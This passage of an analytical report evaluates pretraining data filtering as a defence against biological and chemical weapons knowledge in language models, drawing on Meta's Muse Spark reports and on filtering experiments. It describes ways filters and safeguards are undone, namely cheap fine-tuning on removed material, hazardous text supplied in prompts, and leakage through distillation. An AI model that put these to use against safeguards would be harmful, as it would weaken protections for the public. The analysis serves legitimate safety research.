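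Pretraining a second, unfiltered copy of gpt-oss-20b as a control would have added only roughly a tenth to the total processor time. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time, and gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times less. The control would have provided a level 5 result for a model with three times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, although gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. A third copy, with the filter but without the downsampling, would have separated the effect of the filter from that of the downsampling.

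### Meta's two accounts of Muse Spark's safeguards

Muse Spark is the reasoning model behind the Meta AI assistant. Unlike Llama, it is not open-weight. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons to "pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published the same day, also describes filtering the training data as part of the model's protection.

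These statements go further than Meta's single sentence on filtering for Llama 4 because they link the filter to weapons. But they reach only level 1 on the six-level scale because Meta doesn't name any category of removed material. Meta also doesn't disclose the filtering method, the amount removed or any measured effect.

Crediting a filter with refusals is also odd, because developers teach models to refuse mainly in post-training. Meta does not explain how the filter helped, and in the small models tested by Maini and colleagues, the filtered one complied with harmful requests slightly more often after fine-tuning.

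The section on chemical and biological mitigations in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, does not mention filtering. It covers refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, measures to deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour. Meta says it is withholding the full list of safeguards because publishing it would weaken them, so it may have used a weapons filter without disclosing it.

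Meta AI refused 98.0% of the prompts in BioTIER, a set of 501 requests about dangerous biology, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.7% for GPT-5.4. Meta tested the complete product, including its guardrails, so the result cannot show how much the pretraining filter contributed.

### Whether the "unmitigated" model had filtered data

Before applying safeguards, Meta assessed Muse Spark as likely to be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, which under its framework means the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario. With safeguards, Meta lowered its assessment to "moderate or lower". If the model in the first assessment had been trained on filtered data, the filtering was not enough to keep it out of the higher category.

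The model's pretraining data had almost certainly been filtered by then, if Meta's announcement is accurate. For its WMDP tests and its most sensitive weapons tests, Meta used a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not undergone alignment training. That training comes after pretraining, so skipping it would not restore documents that Meta had removed from the corpus. Meta also says that some safety data remains in the helpful-only version and cannot be fully removed, so it evidently did not build a version without any safety measures. It says that it developed the mitigations in response to the high-risk finding, by which time it was too late to filter the pretraining data.

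Meta does not confirm this directly. Even if it is true, the filter may have made Muse Spark less dangerous, since an unfiltered version could have posed more danger within the same risk category. The filter may also have mainly targeted other material, such as pornography or abuse. Meta does not specify the type of material filtered in its EU summary for Muse Spark, so the high-risk finding does not show that a weapons filter failed.

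### What the biology scores show

The table gives results, in percent, on WMDP and three practical tests. The nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the practical tests, in which models troubleshoot laboratory work or answer questions about handling dangerous pathogens. The last two rows are later versions of Muse Spark, described in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

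| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Molecular biology | Virology | Human pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 88.4 | 85.6 | 54.4 | 49.7 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 51.9 | 49.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 64.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 45.1 | 41.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.9 | 77.1 | 41.2 | 26.1 | 44.9 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 90.3 | 87.2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 60.9 |
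| Muse Spark 1.1 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 |

Muse Spark's score of 88.4% limits how much the filter can have reduced its knowledge on this test. Its margin above chance is 63.4 points, and a perfect model's would be 75. Even if an unfiltered Muse Spark had answered every question correctly, the relative score would be:

63.4 ÷ 75 = 0.85

The filter therefore cut the margin by at most about 15%, and by under 3% if an unfiltered version would have scored the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's filter cut its model's margin by a third. A reduction that large is impossible here, because the unfiltered model would have had to score 120%.

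This limit applies only to what WMDP's biology questions measure. The benchmark leaves out the most sensitive questions, so a narrow filter could remove detailed weapons instructions and hardly affect the score. The limit does not explain why the effect was smaller than in Anthropic's experiment. Meta's filter may have removed less relevant material, or a stronger model may have worked out more answers from what remained.

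OpenAI and Google also say they do some safety filtering, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are not unfiltered controls. If all three companies had removed the same material, their models could score about the same even if filtering had a large effect.

The gaps between the three models' scores are also too small to interpret. Muse Spark's score on the 1,273 biology questions has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, which is larger than its gap with either of the other two models. When Meta retested Gemini 3.1 Pro for its July report, the score fell from 90.1% to 89.5%, a change twice as large as the gap between Muse Spark and GPT-5.4.

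WMDP has also become too easy to show differences between strong models. Meta says frontier models have largely saturated it, and cites an expert score of about 60% on a subset of the questions. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, scored only 2.5 points below Muse Spark on WMDP biology but 23.6 points below it on virology troubleshooting. A filter might therefore make a model much worse at practical work but barely change its WMDP score.

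The practical tests mostly show no sign of missing knowledge. Muse Spark had the highest molecular biology score in the table and did about as well as GPT-5.4 on virology. But it scored 7.3 points below GPT-5.4 and 8.6 points below Gemini on human pathogens, the subject a weapons filter would be most likely to affect.

The filter could have caused this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The test has only 100 questions, so Muse Spark's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Meta also built Muse Spark Contemplating, which has several Muse Spark agents reason at length about the same problem. It scored 5.2 points higher than Muse Spark, although this method adds no documents to the training data. If longer reasoning can close much of the gap, missing facts probably do not explain all of it.

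The virology results also show how far Meta relies on refusals to protect the public from knowledge that the model has. SecureBio marked 63 of the test's 101 text-only questions as questions a model should refuse, and Meta AI refused 86.7% of those 63. When the underlying model did answer, it scored well above the expert baseline on the test.

### Tests closer to weapons work

Meta also ran private tests on the kind of knowledge that WMDP leaves out. Meta and Faculty, an AI company, wrote 44 tasks based on steps that would normally stop an attacker. Experts provided a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called a model's help "possibly enabling" if its answers earned at least half of the points on average. The models had no web access or other tools, so they had to rely on what they learned in training.

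The table gives the number of tasks on which each model reached that standard. Meta does not name the open-weight models. It excluded some of model C's results because the model refused too often.

| Tasks | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Open-weight model A | Open-weight model B | Open-weight model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
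| Planning and other operational work | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

These results are more relevant than the WMDP scores because a weapons filter should target the knowledge these tasks require. Muse Spark could still give possibly enabling help on two thirds of the chemical tasks and half of the biological ones, despite whatever Meta removed from the pretraining data.

These comparisons still don't measure the effect of the filter. Muse Spark reached the standard on only 4 of the 11 tasks about producing biological agents, possibly because a filter had removed some of the necessary information. But model A reached it on only 5, so the tasks may simply be hard. Experts also disagreed about how to mark some answers, and model A graded every model's answers, including its own, so a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence.

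Meta already has a method that could measure the effect of its filter. To evaluate Muse Spark's new pretraining recipe, Meta trained a series of small models and projected how their performance would improve with more computation. It found that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Training such a series with and without the filter could give a level 6 result, as with Reflection's ladder of models.

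### Later versions of Muse Spark

Neither of the later reports changes the finding. In June 2026, Meta again assessed Contemplating as high risk before safeguards, and relied on the same safeguards as for Muse Spark. Its WMDP biology score rose by 1.9 points, more than the original gap between Muse Spark and Gemini. A change in how a model reasons can therefore affect this score as much as any difference there might be between the companies' training data.

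In July, Meta reached the same conclusion about the chemical and biological risk of Muse Spark 1.1. Meta also offered this version to outside developers, who can connect it to their own tools, and added safeguards for that use. The section on chemical and biological mitigations still lists refusals, resistance to attacks, deterrence and monitoring, and does not mention a pretraining filter.

Meta can keep such safeguards in place for all of these models because it controls access to them. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta also distilled Muse into Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model. Meta cannot keep the same safeguards in place for that model. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so hazardous knowledge could pass through the larger model's answers even if the developer filters the smaller model's own data. The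 developer would have to filter those answers too.

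## Independent filtering experiments and their distance from frontier scale

OpenAI has not reported a comparison of gpt-oss with a model trained on unfiltered data, nor has Meta for Muse Spark, but two smaller teams have published such comparisons for their own models. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, covers levels 3 to 5 of the six-level scale (the filter's method, the share of data it removed and its effect). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, also reports a trend across model sizes, which is level 6. Rathi and Radford's work is only partly independent of the developers, since Rathi is affiliated with Anthropic. Both teams trained their models with less than a thousandth of the computation used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

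### What the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more science and more question-and-answer examples. Their word list of 6,178 terms caught 98% of the documents about biological threats in a labelled test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject.

The list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. When a classifier reviewed the documents the list had flagged in the final stage, the share removed fell to 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on about as much science.

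The team deleted anything the classifier scored above 0.0105, in keeping with its policy of removing too much. It also trained a model on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the final one. A commercial developer might find that filter easier to accept, so results for this model would be especially useful, but the team's table of filtering results omits them. The model is public, so anyone can test it.

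### Scores with and without the filter

The table gives accuracy in percent. The multiple-choice column uses the 868 WMDP biology questions that are hard to guess from the options. In the completion test, the researchers present each answer separately and check which one the model rates most likely. Chance is 25% on both. The last column averages MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

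| Filter in main stage / final stage | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list / word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list / list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier / list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier / word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

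The filtered models are close to chance only on the completion test. On multiple choice, filtering reduces above-chance accuracy by 35% to 50%. With 868 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the multiple-choice results are too imprecise to rank the four filters.

Filtering also lowered accuracy on the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, from 73% to 49% with the word list. Guessing well evidently takes some knowledge of biology too, so filtering can remove some of the margin that comes from such guesses.

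General ability hardly changed. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the word list in both stages and by 0.1 points when the classifier reviewed the final stage. Scores on the reading test varied by almost seven points between filtered models, which suggests a lot of chance variation between training runs, so a loss of a point or two could go unnoticed.

The team built both the filter's word list and its classifier from a collection of papers that includes sources for the WMDP questions, so the filter removed the same subjects the team later tested. A developer filtering out real weapons information would have no such guide to what an attacker might ask.

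### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 305 million tokens from the same collection of papers. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

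The attack still needs only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of what the model had already been trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable documents.

That condition may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and that collecting truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. A filter would then protect most against people who cannot assemble such a collection themselves, who are also the people a model would help most.

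### Information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers to measure how well a filtered model uses hazardous information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

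The researchers reply that a person who can search for the right paper could read it without the model. This is fair for a model that only copies an answer from an abstract, but less reassuring for a current frontier model, which can search for many papers, compare them and turn them into a plan.

The weakness could even be useful to a developer that controls access to its model. The developer could filter the training data, then connect the model to a database of the removed material for vetted biologists instead of training a second model for them.

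### Why removing knowledge may differ from changing behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues tested part of their conjecture that filtering is better at keeping models from learning precise facts than at preventing harmful behaviour. They used the models that Maini and colleagues had trained with and without harmful text. The filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour, and prompts containing a series of examples could still elicit it.

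Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining data and then taught their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with individual medical tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They suggest that it learned to refuse more easily because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut does not exist for toxicity, because abusive sentences mostly consist of words that also appear in harmless text.

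The result depends on how the developer filters. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed was poor at learning the refusals and rejected ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

One page in Rathi and Radford's data describes a hydroponic greenhouse and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter must keep or delete the whole page, but their token filter acts only on the medical words and phrases. It can mask those tokens, so that the model sees them but is not trained to predict them, or remove them, which also replaces them with a blank placeholder so that the model never sees them.

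The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for weapons because small models know too little about weapons for a test to show a difference. Their token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Deleting whole documents therefore removes harmless text and leaves scattered medical text behind. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

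At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. Open-ended answers from one token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

The filter was roughly ten times less effective when the researchers began using it only after 40% of training. A developer that filters only the later stages could truthfully say that it filters its training data, but benefit much less than if it had filtered from the start.

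### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The headline result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model with token removal. To calculate it, the researchers measure the filtered model's loss on medical text. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a higher loss means worse prediction. They then use a series of unfiltered models to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

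slowdown = computation used by the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

A slowdown of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model would need one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. The slowdown for document filtering was about 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size across the tested range of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

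*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a similar conversion for models of up to 254 million parameters, because lowering the loss from 3 to 2 takes far more computation than lowering it from 10 to 9. The conversion also turns modest differences in loss into very large differences in computation. In an invented example where loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.05, a filter that causes a 30-fold slowdown raises the loss by about 19%, and one that causes a 7,000-fold slowdown raises it by about 56%. The second filter is clearly better, but the difference in loss is much smaller than the more than 200-fold difference in slowdown.

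Rathi and Radford acknowledge that token filtering also has an advantage on this measure, because masking directly affects how the model learns to predict medical words. The exam results are fairer evidence, but they cover only the largest models because the smaller ones did too badly even without a filter.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Three other studies from 2026 test how the effects of filtering change with model size, all using models smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. A study by AE Studio, with two Anthropic researchers among its co-authors, found the same widening gap in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. It also found that filtering did much worse than the study's own method, GRAM, when only part of the sensitive data was labeled. Partial labeling is closer to what developers face, because every real filter misses some sensitive data.

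Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences as language models predict words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much from the smallest size to the largest as the unfiltered models did. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

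Most of the average effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the largest filtered model did almost as well on the mutation test as the unfiltered one, although the filter had removed all viral proteins. A developer that reported only the average would overstate its protection against flu.

Retraining the largest protein model on the missing families restored its performance for at most about $80. Larger models cost more to retrain, and an attacker also needed a larger share of the original training data to restore their performance. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as language models grew, so it is unclear whether larger filtered models are harder to retrain relative to their original training.

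*DETER* (2026) reports a more discouraging result. A filtered model of about a billion parameters caught up with its unfiltered control on medical text after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. *Deep Ignorance* found much greater resistance to relearning, but the two results are compatible because predicting the style and vocabulary of medical papers is easier than answering questions about them. How durable filtering appears depends heavily on what a study counts as recovery.

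### Why OpenAI and Anthropic found less

| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Unfiltered control | Result on the target subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents on biological threats, up to 8.42% in the main stage | Yes | Margin above chance down 35–50% on multiple choice; near chance on completion |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens | Yes | Near chance on two medical exams |
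| Chen and colleagues, Anthropic | Weapons documents, share not stated | Yes | Margin above chance down 33% |
| Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI | About half of certain biology datasets | No | No substantial difference from o4-mini |

Anthropic's multiple-choice result is closer to the *Deep Ignorance* result than their reputations suggest. The *Deep Ignorance* filter looks much stronger mainly because of its results on the completion test, which Anthropic does not report using.

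The breadth of the filter probably explains part of the remaining gap. Rathi and Radford tried to remove a whole field, and O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms, while Anthropic targeted only weapons information. The *International AI Safety Report*'s view that filtering suits broad domains fits this pattern, but the controlled experiments published when the report came out had used small models, so its view is not conclusive for frontier models.

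Some filters also matched their tests more closely than others. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exams they later used, and O'Brien and colleagues worked from papers behind WMDP. Anthropic's filter was less closely tied to its test, though the company chose its classifier partly for how well it recognised answers to WMDP questions. OpenAI's tests included laboratory questions that were unlikely to reveal whether documents were missing from the training data.

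The text that replaces filtered documents may also affect test results. O'Brien and colleagues tried training their models on deliberately false biology documents, and this often raised scores on the threat questions. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the tests. If text about biology can raise scores this way, the documents Anthropic used to replace what it removed could have hidden part of its filter's effect.

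Finally, gpt-oss is a reasoning model far more capable than the others. It may be able to work out a missing fact from related ones, while a small model has to remember it. None of the experiments in the table varies reasoning ability and filtering separately, so this explanation is untested.

### The distance in computation

The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, since each token requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter. For *Deep Ignorance*, this gives 6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. O'Brien and colleagues put the actual figure higher, at 3.1 × 10²², because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

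Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports that training its 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the table compares other runs with that figure. The estimates for Rathi and Radford and for AE Studio assume 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for the "compute-optimal" training both describe. The estimate for Beam counts only the parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Llama 3 used |
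|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, largest | 1.8 billion | 36 billion (assumed) | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 96,000 times as much |
| AE Studio, largest | 5 billion | 100 billion (assumed) | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 13,000 times as much |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1,700 times as much |
| Reflection's Beam | 23.4 billion active | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 11 times as much |
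| Llama 3, largest | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | – |

These gaps probably understate the distance to the current frontier, because Llama 3 is two years old and the largest training runs of 2026 are likely bigger. Comparing processor time gives a similar result without any assumption about tokens. One *Deep Ignorance* run took about 15,600 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, while gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours, about 134 times as many.

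The experiments were also cheap by frontier standards. A $476,000 contract covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, whereas a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A filtered model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* and its control would together cost about $125,000 to train, at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100.

### Why the trend may not continue

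Three studies found that filtering had a larger effect in larger models, which is encouraging, but applying their trends to Llama 3's scale means extrapolating thousands of times beyond the data. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that get through the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt.

The amount of harmful text a filter misses also grows with the corpus. Llama 3's corpus was about 28 times the size of the one for *Deep Ignorance*, so if missed text made up the same share of both, Llama 3's would contain about 28 times as much of it. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made an accurate filter much less effective.

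*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that strict quality filters lose their advantage over looser ones once models are large enough and train for long enough. These filters aim to raise general ability, so the result does not carry over directly to safety. It still suggests caution, because it shows that the ranking of filters can reverse as models grow. Reflection also found that looser quality thresholds worked better for its larger models.

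Labelling could also become harder. Rathi and Radford used Claude to help label data for models far weaker than Claude, but a developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. An older model may still recognise a virology protocol, but it could miss a harmless-looking passage that only the new model can exploit.
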